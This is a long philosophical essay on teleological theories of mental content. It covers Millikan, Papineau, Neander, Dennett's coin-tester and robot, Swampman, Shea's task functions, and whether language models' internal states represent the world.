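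The producer and the consumer can also be parts of one animal. A monkey's visual system may produce a certain brain state whenever the monkey sees an eagle, and its motor system may respond to that state by making the monkey look up. On this theory, interpreting the state is only acting in a way that suits a certain condition. If interpreting it meant having a further thought, we would need to explain the meaning of that thought too, and so on without end. If the theory is right, the monkey's brain state has original intentionality, because it is about eagles without getting its meaning from anyone else.

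Oxygen was also among the conditions that made looking up at an eagle useful, since a monkey without it would have died anyway. That does not make "there is oxygen" part of what the eagle call means. Defenders of the theory reply that a signal's content includes only conditions specific to that signal, and oxygen is present whether or not a monkey calls.

### Desires and the success of action

Papineau developed his theory in the 1980s and 1990s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, the theory begins with desires. The content of a desire is the effect that selection favoured it for producing. The content of a belief is then, roughly, the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. Thirst, for example, has the function of getting water into the body. When a belief sends a thirsty monkey to a stream, going there will satisfy its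 thirst if there is water in the stream, so the content of the belief is that there is water in the stream.

In *Teleosemantics* he gives a more general version, which also covers animals without desires. Suppose a consumer has the biological purpose of achieving an end E, and it responds to a representation R with behaviour B. The content of R is the condition C that ensures B achieves E. For the thirsty monkey, the consumer is the thirst, E is getting water and B is walking to the stream.

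Papineau uses the idea of specific functions, which he takes from Neander, to explain why not every desire is ultimately a desire to have descendants, even though every biological trait contributes in the end to survival and reproduction. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, not to get oxygen round the body, because the lungs might be at fault if the oxygen doesn't get there. Likewise, thirst has performed its specific function once water is in the body, even if a diseased stomach makes the water useless.

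A false belief can still lead to success. Suppose the stream has dried up but the monkey comes across a pool on the way. Its thirst has achieved its end, but only by luck, because the belief did not do its job of matching the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. A harder case is a belief that is useful because it is false. Suppose most people overrate their social standing and this makes them more enterprising. Papineau, who does not vouch for the psychology, answers that such a belief has two functions, to raise the person's confidence and to guide action. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest to win a hundred dollars will not get the money if she is wrong about how popular she is.

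The more serious difficulties concern the guarantee. Nobody acts on a single belief. The monkey must also be right about where the stream is and about its ability to walk there. Papineau answers by applying the formula to whole sets of beliefs and working out the content of each belief by comparing the different sets it belongs to. But even if every belief in a set is true, the action may fail because of something the monkey has no beliefs about, such as a landslide. Philosophers have suggested ways to mend the formula, but it is not clear that any of them works.

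Unusual desires raise a similar problem. The inventor wants a perpetual motion machine, but selection can't have favoured this desire for producing such machines, since nothing ever has. Papineau can answer that the desire is made up of concepts, which get their meaning from their part in simpler thoughts. He applies this to the thought that "old tables make good toothpicks", which he suspects nobody had before him. As with a new bee dance, its meaning comes from the system that produces such combinations. But the meaning of the concepts themselves still needs explaining, and it is hard to believe that genes for thinking about toothpicks ever spread. Teleosemanticists therefore also appeal to learning and culture as kinds of selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the weightiest objection to these theories comes from sophisticated concepts, such as democracy and quarks, but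 adds that no other naturalistic theory of content has explained them yet either.

### What the senses respond to

Neander starts with the system that produces a representation. A visual system goes into a certain state, which she writes as RED, when something red is in front of the eyes. If selection favoured the system partly because it responds to red things in this way, then responding to them is one of its functions, and RED means that something red is present. If a contrast effect puts the system into the same state in front of a grey patch, the state is false.

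But a tomato produces RED only through the light it reflects, and the system must also have the function of responding to that light. According to Neander, RED is about the tomato's surface and not the light because the system responds to the light as a means of responding to red surfaces, and not the other way round.

Neander offers this only as a theory of perception. Millikan and others observe that no such theory could work for the concept of tomorrow, because no tomorrow has ever caused anyone to think about it. Neander can accept this, but she then needs another account of how thoughts that go beyond perception get their content.

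### The frog and the pellet

Frogs catch flies by darting out their tongues. A healthy frog will also snap at a pellet, provided that the pellet is small, dark and moving. In both cases the frog's visual system produces the same signal, which sets off the tongue. Whether the frog has made a mistake about the pellet depends on what the signal means, and each of the three theories assigns it a different meaning.

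| Theory | What the signal means | Is it false of a pellet? | Is it false of an insect with no food value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neander's | There is something small, dark and moving | No | No |
| Papineau's | There is a flying insect | Yes | No |
| Millikan's | There is frog food | Yes | Yes |

Neander argues that selection can only have favoured frogs for sensitivities they had. A frog's eyes respond to size, darkness and motion, but the nutrients in a fly make no difference to the signal. Millikan starts from the system that uses the signal to move the tongue. Its function is to provide food, and it succeeded in the past because there was food where the tongue went. Papineau also starts from this system, but he thinks its specific function is to catch flying insects, so if the frog catches an insect and cannot digest it, the fault is not in that system.

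Fodor argued that we can't use a history of selection to choose between such answers. In a pond where all flies are small, dark, moving things and nothing else is, every frog that snapped at flies also snapped at small, dark, moving things, and benefited just as much. So we can describe the function of the frog's detector in either way. If the content of the frog's signal depends on which description we choose, the signal has no definite meaning of its own.

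But two properties that always occur together can have different effects. Elliott Sober illustrated this with a toy that sorts balls by letting the smallest ones fall through a series of holes. The smallest balls happen to be green, so only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. In Fodor's pond, the darkness and movement of the flies affected the frogs' eyes, and the nutrients in the flies kept the frogs alive. If the flies had been invisible, the frogs would not have snapped at them, and if they had been empty shells, the habit of snapping at them would not have spread.

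So the history does distinguish the properties, but a problem remains because both contributed to the success of the frog's ancestors. Neander described the general problem in 1995 with an imaginary population of antelopes. A change in the shape of their haemoglobin lets them take up more oxygen, so they can live on higher ground, where the summer grass is richer. As a result, they are better fed and have more young. Selection favoured the new haemoglobin for all of these effects. Similarly, the frog's signal leads to catching an insect, swallowing it, digesting it and eventually having more offspring, so a critic can ask why the signal doesn't mean "stomach filler" or "reproduction enhancer".

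Papineau again uses specific functions to answer this. Catching is specific to the prey-catching system, because if a caught insect doesn't reach the stomach, the swallowing mechanism may be to blame. A critic might say the signal belongs equally to a larger system for getting prey into the stomach. Papineau replies that we can divide that larger system into catching and swallowing without mentioning the signal. We need to mention it only when we divide the prey-catching system into parts. He had earlier thought the signal's meaning was indeterminate, but he changed his mind because of this argument.

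However, the same method can lead to Neander's answer. The frog's prey-catching system has a part that detects things and a part that moves the tongue, and the detector's most immediate job is to respond to things that are small, dark and moving. On Neander's view, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has detected exactly what it is built to detect. Frogs can still misrepresent things, since one with a damaged thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. Papineau thinks Neander is wrong to assume that nothing in a healthy animal can malfunction merely because its surroundings are unhelpful. On his view, bad luck in the environment can be enough to make a healthy frog's signal false, just as a cloud can make a healthy monkey's call false.

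When a lamp stood beside the thermostat's sensor, the owner's interest in a warm room was the only reason to say that the thermostat was failing. Millikan and Papineau hope to replace the owner's interest with past benefits to frogs. This is an improvement, because those benefits occurred whether or not anyone was interested in them. But the history also includes the sensitivity that Neander emphasises, and nothing in it shows that the benefits are the part that determines meaning.

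Each side also has to accept awkward results. Paul Pietroski invented creatures called the kimu, whose only predators, the snorf, hunt in the valleys at dawn. A mutation makes red things cause an enjoyable brain state in some kimu. These kimu climb hills in the morning to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that no snorf are nearby, although a kimu may never have seen a snorf. Pietroski observes that if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them.

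Papineau replies that what the state represents depends on what else it does. If it only sends kimu up hills, he sees nothing wrong in saying that it represents safety. If kimu could also use it to find apples or avoid blood, it would represent red, because only the presence of red would explain success in all these activities. On Neander's theory, the state represents red in both cases.

Theories like Millikan's may also make contents too specific. A frog gained nothing from catching an infected fly, or a healthy one while a crow stood nearby, so on such a theory the frog's signal seems to mean "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan denies this, arguing that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing such a specific signal only if something that reached the eyes carried information about infections and crows. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the content depend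 partly on what the signal's producer can detect, as Neander thought it did.

Nicholas Agar combines the candidates into "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez prefers "fly", because being a fly explains why the other properties go together. Neander supports her answer by pointing to the science of vision, where researchers usually assume that animals represent the surface features of things before anything deeper. Biologists who study the frog's eye may have good reason to attribute a different content from those who study its feeding.

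Dennett thinks it does no harm if the signal has no definite meaning. Karl Bergman compares this indeterminacy to vagueness and argues that it need not extend to human beliefs. This seems right for frogs. A person who notices that something is a pellet and not a fly can refuse to eat it, so the difference between the contents affects what she does. A frog that snaps at both in the same way gives us no such reason to choose one content over the other.

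### From the signal to the animal

Even if Papineau is right that the signal means there is a flying insect to the left, the frog may not want the insect, or even think it is there. According to the physiologists Papineau cites, frogs have no central system in which something like beliefs could serve desires. One channel from the senses guides the frog in catching prey, another guides it round obstacles, and a third makes it jump away from looming threats. Damage to the frog's visual system can remove one of these abilities and leave the others. Papineau concludes that there are no good grounds for attributing desires to frogs.

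On his account, the function of catching insects belongs to the prey-catching system, just as the function of pumping blood belongs to the heart. A frog doesn't intend to circulate its blood just because its heart has that function, so it need not be trying to catch anything just because one of its parts has the function of catching insects. We can use the theory to tell when that part has failed, but this is different from the animal failing to get what it was after.

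Tyler Burge makes the related objection that teleosemantics counts far too many states as representations. Millikan's theory arguably implies that every living thing has representations. On that view, the chemical signal that guides *E. coli* towards sugar means something like "more food this way", and if a chemist adds an indigestible substance that binds to the cell's receptors, the signal is false. Burge thinks a state should count as a representation only if calling it one helps to explain something, and he thinks that it never does in bacteria.

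Papineau holds that we need content to explain success. If someone believes that there are lobsters in a bay and puts her traps there, the belief explains where she puts them, but only its truth explains why she catches lobsters. The truth of the bacterium's signal could likewise explain why it gets food, but so could the fact that it swam towards something it could digest. Content becomes more useful when many different activities depend on the same state, because the state's truth then explains success in all of them.

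Some defenders of teleosemantics accept that even bacteria have representations, while others add requirements that exclude bacteria. Burge thinks that real perception begins with perceptual constancies, such as the ability to register an object as the same size whether it is near or far. Peter Schulte adopts this view and limits sensory representations to systems with perceptual constancies. Patrick Butlin requires that one process in the consumer generate behaviour and a separate process fit that behaviour to the surroundings.

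Papineau's answer about the kimu suggests a requirement that would bring in the whole animal, namely that a state be available for many purposes. A monkey can use its knowledge of where the stream is to drink when it is thirsty, to find other monkeys or to avoid a leopard that waits there. It is then natural to say that the monkey, and not merely a part of it, knows where the stream is. Monkeys differ from frogs in this respect because of how their parts work together now, not because of their histories of selection, which are equally long. A teleosemanticist can accept this, provided that selection still explains what the shared state is about.

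Even when the whole animal is the producer, the meaning of a signal need not match any purpose the animal has. The vervet's eagle call gets its meaning, that there is an eagle, from what the call did for those who heard it. Millikan's theory does not require the caller to want to warn anyone, or to know that other monkeys will look up.

People can also have purposes that conflict with the functions of their own states. The function of hunger is to get a person to eat. When a woman is on hunger strike, her hunger is not achieving this, but she is not failing in what she set out to do. Perhaps a more elaborate history of learning and culture explains the content of her desire to protest. We could then use the theory to specify exactly what would satisfy each desire, but this would still leave out that the protest is her aim and that she has decided to resist her hunger.

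## Designed systems and systems without a history

Teleosemantics bases meaning on function, and a machine has its functions because someone designed it to do something, so any meaning in it appears to belong to the designer. The theory also seems to imply that the states of a creature that came into existence by accident a moment ago have no meaning, since nothing has selected its parts for anything.

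### The coin-tester in Panama

Dennett examined the problem of design using the part of a drinks machine that accepts US quarters and rejects other objects. When a quarter goes in, the device enters a state, Q, which we might interpret as "there is a genuine US quarter here now". It mistakenly rejects some good quarters and enters Q when given certain worthless metal discs, or slugs. But physics gives us no reason to call these mistakes, because the right kind of slug produces Q by the same physical laws as a quarter does. The device is a quarter-detector rather than a quarter-or-slug-detector only because the people who design, own and use it want quarters.

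Suppose someone ships the device to Panama. American mints struck the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so vending machines can't distinguish the two coins, though people can by looking at the designs. The device is now used to accept quarter-balboas, and a US quarter counts as a slug. The state that used to mean a US quarter now means a quarter-balboa, even though nothing inside the device has changed.

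Dennett agreed with Millikan that what the coin detector's first acceptance of a coin in Panama means depends on how the device got there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, then detecting them is its function from the start. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa means nothing, though somebody may soon notice how useful it is and start using it.

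Fodor thought the example irrelevant to minds. He agreed with Searle that such artifacts have only derived intentionality, so we can say whatever is convenient about the device in Panama. Dennett replied that people are in the same position. He imagined a man, Jones, who looks out of his window and thinks he sees a horse. Dennett's version of Twin Earth has schmorses instead of horses, and only a trained biologist could tell the two apart. If someone moves Jones there and he looks at a schmorse, he may falsely believe he is seeing a horse, or truly believe he is seeing a schmorse. Most of Dennett's opponents think there is a fact about which belief Jones has, however hard it is to discover, but Dennett thinks there need not be one.

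Unlike the coin-tester, Jones can say that he was wrong if a biologist explains why the animal isn't a horse. This looks like evidence of what he believed before. Dennett would say that the explanation gives Jones a more definite belief than he had. He says this about an imaginary tribe with a word for the explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. He thinks that when they apply the word to acetylene, there is no fact about whether they are making a mistake until somebody teaches them some chemistry.

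### The robot and the sleeper

Dennett's other thought experiment concerns a much more capable machine. Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. You can't rely on your descendants to look after it for four hundred years. You could put the capsule in a fixed installation with a good supply of water and sunlight, but the installation couldn't move if someone wanted to build a motorway there. So you build a giant robot to carry the capsule with you inside.

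Since you will be unconscious, the robot has to find its own energy, recognise dangers and make its own plans. If other people have the same idea, it will have to compete with their robots for fuel and judge when to form an alliance. It may spend a century on a plan you never thought of. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon both you and its mission. To manage all this, it would have to monitor its own internal states, and it could tell us what it took them to mean.

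On Fodor's view, as Dennett understands it, the robot still has only derived intentionality, because people built it for a purpose of theirs. Dennett argues that whoever accepts this has to accept something similar about human beings:

1. If a system exists because of a design that serves something else's ends, its states have only derived meaning, however sophisticated it is.
2. Natural selection designed human beings. In Richard Dawkins's phrase of 1976, we are "survival machines" for our genes, as the robot is for the sleeper.
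3. So human thoughts have only derived meaning.
4. Natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing.
5. So human meaning derives from a process that means nothing.

Dennett traces our meaning to the process of selection because, on his account, selection does the designing and genes only benefit from it. He accepts that this makes our meaning borrowed, and he thinks that is an advantage of his view. A chain of borrowed meanings has to begin somewhere, and it is better for it to begin with something that needs no interpreter. He says that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper.

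Dennett also concludes that we have no special authority about what our own thoughts mean, because their meaning depends on a history we may know nothing about. And where the history supports more than one account of a function, he thinks nothing settles which is right. The panda's "thumb", for instance, is a wrist bone that has come to serve as a thumb, and he sees no point in asking whether it is really a wrist bone or a thumb.

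But someone who is sure that their thoughts have meaning of their own can also reverse the argument and treat the third step as a reason to reject the first. The robot might then have meanings of its own too. Dennett's opponents can't easily keep both the rule about artifacts and the exception for people unless they find a relevant difference between an engineer and natural selection.

### Whether selection lends meaning

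In *Defending Non-Derived Content*, Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa deny that natural selection gives our thoughts their content in the way that we give a street sign its content. A street sign means something because drivers and road engineers use it. People may be born with some innate representations, but these are not representations *for* the genes, because genes don't use them. Adams and Aizawa also think Dennett fails to deal with the "lone thinker", presumably someone who has thoughts although there is nobody else to give them meaning.

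They believe that language gets its meaning from thought, but their case doesn't depend on that. Even if meaningful calls or words came first and thoughts acquired their content from them, something would still have content that was not derived.

Causing something to have a property is different from lending it that property. The moon would go dark if the sun did, because its light is borrowed, but a candle lit from another keeps burning after the first goes out. A printed word resembles the moon because its meaning is derived. Beliefs resemble the candle, since they would keep their content if natural selection stopped tomorrow.

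On Millikan's theory, however, a thought depends on its history more closely than a flame does. A candle lit by lightning would burn as well as any other, but a brain assembled by lightning would contain no thoughts. Still, a thought can depend on its history without borrowing its meaning. A woman is a grandmother only because of certain past births, and she has not borrowed that status from anyone. Selection also had no meaning to lend, as Dennett himself insists. So if original intentionality is aboutness that nobody's use or interpretation supplies, human thoughts can have it even if Dennett is right about where they came from.

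Richard Menary (2010) points out that Adams and Aizawa concede that derived and underived contents differ only in how a thing comes to have them, and he doubts that the distinction matters for cognition. It may not matter for explaining how someone solves a problem with pencil and paper. But it still matters when we ask whose content it is, just as the difference between borrowed and earned money matters when we ask whose money it is, even though both buy the same things.

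This defence of human meaning also supports the case for original meaning in the robot. Its engineers caused it to exist, but they may never have interpreted the state that leads it, two centuries later, to avoid a certain rival. Unlike natural selection, however, the engineers had meanings of their own that they could assign to the robot's states. If they labelled one circuit "low fuel" and built everything else to suit the label, we have some reason to trace that circuit's meaning to them. Having a designer therefore doesn't by itself rule out original meaning, but it leaves open which of the robot's states, if any, have meaning beyond what the designer assigned.

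### Assigned functions and learning

Dretske distinguished functions that people assign from functions that arise naturally. A doorbell's ring is supposed to indicate that someone is at the door, but it does not indicate this when a short circuit causes it. The ring has this function because people installed the bell for that purpose. If they had connected the bell to a smoke detector, the same sound would have meant fire. A thing has a natural function regardless of what anyone intends, and Dretske thought that a state needs such a function to have meaning of its own.

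Dretske was dissatisfied with natural selection as a source of functions in cases like the ocean bacteria that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. These bacteria contain tiny magnets, whose pull towards magnetic north leads them down into mud that is relatively free of oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. We could say that the magnets misrepresented where the safe mud was, or that their function was only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did perfectly. Adding a light sensor would not help, because the combined signal might then mean "magnetic north or less light".

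In 1986 Dretske proposed that only a creature able to learn could escape this problem. A child who knows dogs by sight can learn to recognise one by its bark, or by muddy prints in the hall, and could go on learning new signs indefinitely. Her state then couldn't mean any fixed list of signs, so it means the dog. The coin-tester has one way of detecting quarters and will never learn another. Philosophers still dispute whether the proposal works, partly because at any moment the child has learned only a limited number of signs.

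Dretske thought that artifacts, like animals, could learn. He wrote to Dennett that we could in principle build an artifact "that acquired original intentionality", but not one that had it at the moment of its creation. However well engineers foresee a robot's surroundings, its states have only the functions they assigned until it learns something. Suppose it later learns that a certain species of bird gathers near fresh water, and starts to follow the birds. The state that responds to the birds now guides the robot because that state has led it to water, so the state has a function that no engineer assigned.

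Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the period in which a state acquires its meaning and the period in which it can be wrong, and he doubted that learning has such a clear end. If the robot follows some gulls to the sea while it is still learning, we don't know whether it has made a mistake or whether gulls have become part of what the state means.

A vague boundary does not defeat the account, since there is no exact moment when someone learning French begins to speak it. Dretske can also reply that the state came to control the robot's movements because following birds had led to fresh water. Following the gulls to the sea did nothing to strengthen the state, so that trip doesn't help fix its meaning, even if it happened early. This reply depends on the robot learning from results. If it only learned which things tend to occur together, Fodor's objection would be much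 stronger.

Fodor also objected that the account leaves no room for innate representations. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, rolls the other eggs out of the nest before it has had time to learn. Dretske accepted this consequence and told Dennett that he didn't think there were any innate concepts or beliefs, although some psychologists hold that a few basic concepts are innate. Dennett replied that if learning can give a state a natural function within one lifetime, selection can do so over many generations. By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement for content but kept it for content that explains behaviour.

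### Swampman

A system that has learned nothing and descends from nothing is the hardest case for all these theories. Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (1996) quotes the passage in which Davidson introduced such a system in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

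Davidson thought there was a difference between himself and Swampman. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. Davidson did not see how Swampman could mean anything by the sounds he makes, or have any thoughts.

The selected-effect account of functions leads to the same verdict, which most people find hard to accept. *What Really Lives in the Swamp* sets out the objection that Swampman will answer questions thoughtfully, and that this is as clear a case of using representations as there could be. So he seems to have representations without any history of selection. Rosa Cao adds that historical accounts fit uneasily with psychology and neuroscience, where researchers posit representations freely. A neuroscientist who recorded from Swampman's visual cortex would get the same readings as from Davidson's.

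Neander tried to weaken the intuition by arguing that it comes from a habit that misleads us about Swampman. Anything in nature that looks as intricately organised for a purpose as an eye does is the result of selection, so we have learned to infer function from appearance. Swampman's eyes look as if they were for seeing, but they have no function, and we make a similar mistake about his thoughts.

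Neander and Millikan also argue that intuitions are the wrong test. In 1700, people could easily imagine water that was not H₂O, but if water is H₂O, what they imagined was impossible. In the same way, a Swampman with beliefs may be easy to imagine but impossible. The hidden nature of belief would be a history rather than a chemical structure, but biology has other kinds defined by history. Resembling a woman, however closely, does not make someone her daughter. Millikan holds that scientific kinds support inferences from one member to another because something explains why the members are alike, as common ancestry does for tigers. Nothing explains why Swampman is like a human being, so on her view he is neither a thinker nor a member of our species.

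The comparison with water is less helpful than it seems. Chemists found that samples of water share a structure that explains how water behaves. The thinkers we know of have both a history of selection or learning and a suitable internal organisation, so studying them doesn't tell us which makes them thinkers. Swampman has the organisation without the history. This is why people who favour organisation find the example so persuasive, and why defenders of history have to argue from the rest of their theory that it should not count.

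Papineau concedes more. He says that teleosemantics is a claim about what beliefs are in the actual world, where there is no Swampman. In his view, a Swampman with beliefs may be possible, but that would no more refute the theory than the possibility of a plastic heart refutes an account of what human hearts are made of. Peter Schulte objects that a theory of what having a belief consists in can't allow beliefs that consist in something else. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argue that Papineau's version of the theory turns into a form of functionalism.

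Consciousness makes the case harder. Many philosophers think that what someone experiences depends only on the current state of their body. If they are right, Swampman has a sensation of red when he looks at a tomato. It then presumably seems to him that something is red, which is a state with content. Dretske avoided this conclusion by denying that experience depends only on the body's current state. Neander and Papineau accept that Swampman might be conscious but deny that consciousness must involve intentionality.

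Philosophers who leave history out of their account of function avoid the problem. On Bence Nanay's theory, a part has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's heart then has the function of pumping blood from the first beat, and his thoughts have content. Critics have attacked this account heavily, and the historical theories remain standard.

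### Shea's task functions

Nicholas Shea keeps a role for history but makes the requirement much easier to meet. He asks which of the outcomes a system produces count as successes. In a reply to critics, he proposes that, at least in many central cases, the successes are the outcomes that are task functions. An outcome must meet two conditions to be a task function.

The outcome must be robust, meaning that the system produces it in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. If a plant closes its flowers only when the temperature changes, the outcome is not robust. If the plant also closes them in response to changes in light, the outcome is robust, but only just.

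Something must also explain why the system tends to produce it. Usually this is a process that stabilised the tendency, and Shea recognises three:

- **Natural selection.** Bees that dance bring in more nectar, so dancing spread.
- **Learning from feedback.** A rat that gets food for pressing a bar presses it again.
- **Persistence.** An animal that finds food survives, and so does its tendency to look for food.

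He also allows deliberate design to take the place of these processes, which means the robot could have task functions on the day it leaves the factory. But such functions depend on what the designers wanted, so they don't help show whether the robot has meanings of its own. The other three processes don't depend on anyone's wishes in this way.

A system with task functions represents something if it performs them using internal states that have a useful relation to its surroundings. The states may correlate with things outside the system, or their arrangement may match the arrangement of those things.

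Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain what this implies for Swampman. When he first stands up in the swamp, his states have no settled content. They can acquire it once he begins to act, learn from the results and survive because of what he does. This is easier to believe than the view that he must wait for his descendants to evolve, but it is still strange. When he reaches for the milk in Davidson's fridge on his first morning, his state is about nothing. A few weeks later he reaches for it in the same way, and his state represents the milk. Nothing obvious happens in between, so Fodor's question about the whistle arises again.

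### What training selects

A neural network trained on data has a history that shaped its insides in detail, unlike Swampman or the coin-tester. Natural selection works on a population of variants that reproduce, whereas training usually makes a long series of small changes to the connections in one network. Justin Garson has argued that keeping some things and not others can count as selection even without reproduction, and Shea's category of learning from feedback does not require reproduction either. It is harder to say what training selects *for*.

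In the first stage of training, a language model receives a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. A common measure of its error, the loss, is

loss = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text reads "the capital of Poland is Warsaw" and the model gave "Warsaw" a probability of 0.25. The loss is about 1.39. If a change to the connections raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.69, and the training procedure makes changes in that direction. If the text had said "Kraków", the same procedure would have made "Kraków" more likely. Nothing in the formula refers to Poland.

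Williams (2025) applies Shea's principles in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* and concludes that a large language model's task is to produce probable continuations. True sentences are often probable, but their truth did not drive the changes made to the model in training.

Many models then go through a second stage, in which people compare pairs of answers, engineers train another network to predict the raters' preferences, and that network's scores guide further changes to the model. Williams argues that this gives the model a different task. The raters reject an answer because it is false or unhelpful, so the meaning of the words now affects which tendencies survive. In his hypothetical example, Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but few people have heard the news. A model that still answers "Warsaw" succeeds if its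 task is to predict what people write, but fails if its task is to answer correctly.

Williams is right that meaning enters the process at this stage, but it is less clear that truth does. Raters reward what they believe and what pleases them. If most of them share a false belief, training will favour it. We could describe the model's task as telling the truth, as winning the raters' approval or as getting a high score from the network that imitates them. The frog and the fly raise the same problem. A teleosemanticist who says that the frog's signal means food will be inclined to say that the model's task is truth, since raters approve of answers mostly because they take them to be true. One who follows Neander will look for what the training process could detect, which was the score.

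Because people chose what to reward, one can ask whether they merely assigned these functions. A guide dog's trainer also chooses what to reward, but few would say that what the dog perceives at a kerb has only the meaning the trainer gives it. The trainer's purposes explain why the dog learned to stop there, but the dog's state doesn't need the trainer's interpretation to be about the kerb. The same reasoning applies to a network, whose internal states formed during training without anyone choosing or even knowing what they would be. One difference is that food is good for the dog whether or not a trainer uses it as a reward, while a lower loss does nothing for the network.

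### Maps inside a language model

Even a model whose only task is to predict words might represent the world in order to do so. Williams considers models that receive and produce only text, and looks in them for a structural correspondence, a way of pairing internal states with outside things so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. For example, some cells in a rat's brain are each most active in a certain place, and cells for neighbouring places are more strongly connected. According to some accounts of how rats plan a route, the brain uses this pattern to find the shortest way to a goal.

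Researchers have found correspondences in language models too. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the internal states that colour words produced in three models with a standard chart of how alike different colours look. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar states, although the match was modest. Others have found directions in a model's internal states that correspond to the order of historical events or to positions on the globe.

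These findings don't yet show that the models represent colours or places. Correspondences are very easy to find, and Williams remarks that patterns in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between some asteroids. A more plausible alternative than chance is that the models rely only on patterns of word use. How people use "turquoise" and "navy" reflects how the colours look, so a model that matches those patterns will match the colours too.

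Williams therefore asks whether the model exploits the correspondence. To do so, the model's processing must respond to the internal relations in question, and the model's success must depend on how well those relations match the world. If brain cells differed slightly in hue, those differences might match something outside the brain, but they would fail the first condition because nothing in the brain responds to the hue of its cells.

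There is some evidence for the first. Jack Merullo and colleagues studied how models answer questions about capital cities and found that certain layers add a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state. This turned a state that would have led to "Poland" into one that led to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector to states for other countries, the model often gave the right capital or at least became more likely to, though in 37 per cent of cases the vector had no effect.

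A study by Yida Chen and colleagues (2023) bears on the second. When they made a model's internal state for a city match the city's real position less well, the model became worse at naming the country. Williams points out two gaps. These models had gone through only the first stage of training, so their success should be measured by whether they predicted likely words, not whether they gave correct answers. The researchers also did not compare how well the internal states matched geography with how well they matched patterns of word use.

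He suggests an experiment that would do this. "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja", although Canberra and Abuja are the capitals. Researchers could adjust a model's internal states to match either the real capitals or the most common word pairs, and see which adjustment improves its performance more. A model that predicts words might still do better with the real capitals, for example if it computes the correct capital before imitating a writer who gets capitals wrong.

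Landau and Keren discuss a bolder claim, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. The claim is that as models grow larger and more capable, their internal states become more alike, even when one model processes text and another processes images. Researchers measure this by checking whether two models represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. Huh and colleagues suggested that the models converge because they all approximate a single underlying reality.

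According to Landau and Keren, agreement between models can't show what any of them represents. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that larger models offer more opportunities for chance resemblance. Correcting for this removed much of the apparent convergence, although some more local similarities remained. But even perfect agreement would not show what the models represent. A thousand coin-testers from the same factory would group the same coins together, but we would still have to find out where each one was used, and why it was there, to know whether it was detecting quarters or quarter-balboas.

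## Self-maintaining systems and whose good a purpose serves

A torpedo that hits a ship blows up, and one that misses runs out of fuel and sinks. Neither outcome is better for the torpedo. The navy wanted to sink the ship, so it is natural to say the goal was the navy's. Nahas reports that even Ernst Mayr, who thought biology had solved the problem of purpose, held that the naval officer, not the torpedo, determines the target. But sugar is good for *E. coli* whether or not anyone has plans for the cell, because the cell dies if it runs out of fuel.

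Perhaps a purpose belongs to whatever benefits from it. Selected-effect theories already appeal to benefits, but those benefits went to ancestors. Other theories start with what a system does now to keep itself existing.

### Jonas on cybernetics

The philosopher Hans Jonas published a critique of cybernetics in 1953. In it he compared a ship steered by a pilot with one steered by a feedback device. The pilot may rely on instruments to find the way and on motors to move the rudder, but the purpose is still the pilot's, and nobody thinks that pilot and ship have merged into one purposeful thing. The 1943 definitions were based only on behaviour, so they attributed the purpose to the whole assembly in both cases. Jonas thought this was plainly wrong when a pilot was steering.

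A cybernetician could answer that the pilot's purpose is now in the device. Jonas replied that keeping a ship on course is only a means, and that the pilot has some reason for making the voyage. If he is only following orders, he is acting as a robot, and we have to ask about his commander's reasons instead. Jonas thought these questions stop only when we reach "the ends by which we live".

He also rejected the comparison between an overcorrecting machine and the patient whose hand swings more and more widely as he tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth. The patient's movement is a failure because he is trying to drink. Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher who had also trained in medicine, similarly held that machines have no pathology. He argued that there are doctors because people feel ill, so illness can't simply be a departure from the average that doctors detect.

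Jonas's positive claim, which he based on metabolism, is that an organism's most basic goal is "to be". A stone goes on existing if nothing happens to it, but an organism has to keep taking in food and replacing its own material. An engine also consumes fuel, but the fuel passes through while the cylinders stay as they were. An engine with an empty tank will start if someone fills it a year later, whereas a bacterium that goes without energy for long enough falls apart, and adding sugar afterwards won't bring it back.

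This gives the organism a stake in events, at least in the sense that its existence depends on what happens. Jonas went further. He thought that we know from our own lives what it is to need and strive for something, and that an observer without a body could study metabolism and never see its point. He admitted that reasoning from our experience to that of other organisms was "scientific high treason". *Naturalized Teleology* (2023) describes him as basing the reality of purposes on phenomenology, the study of lived experience, rather than on scientific explanation.

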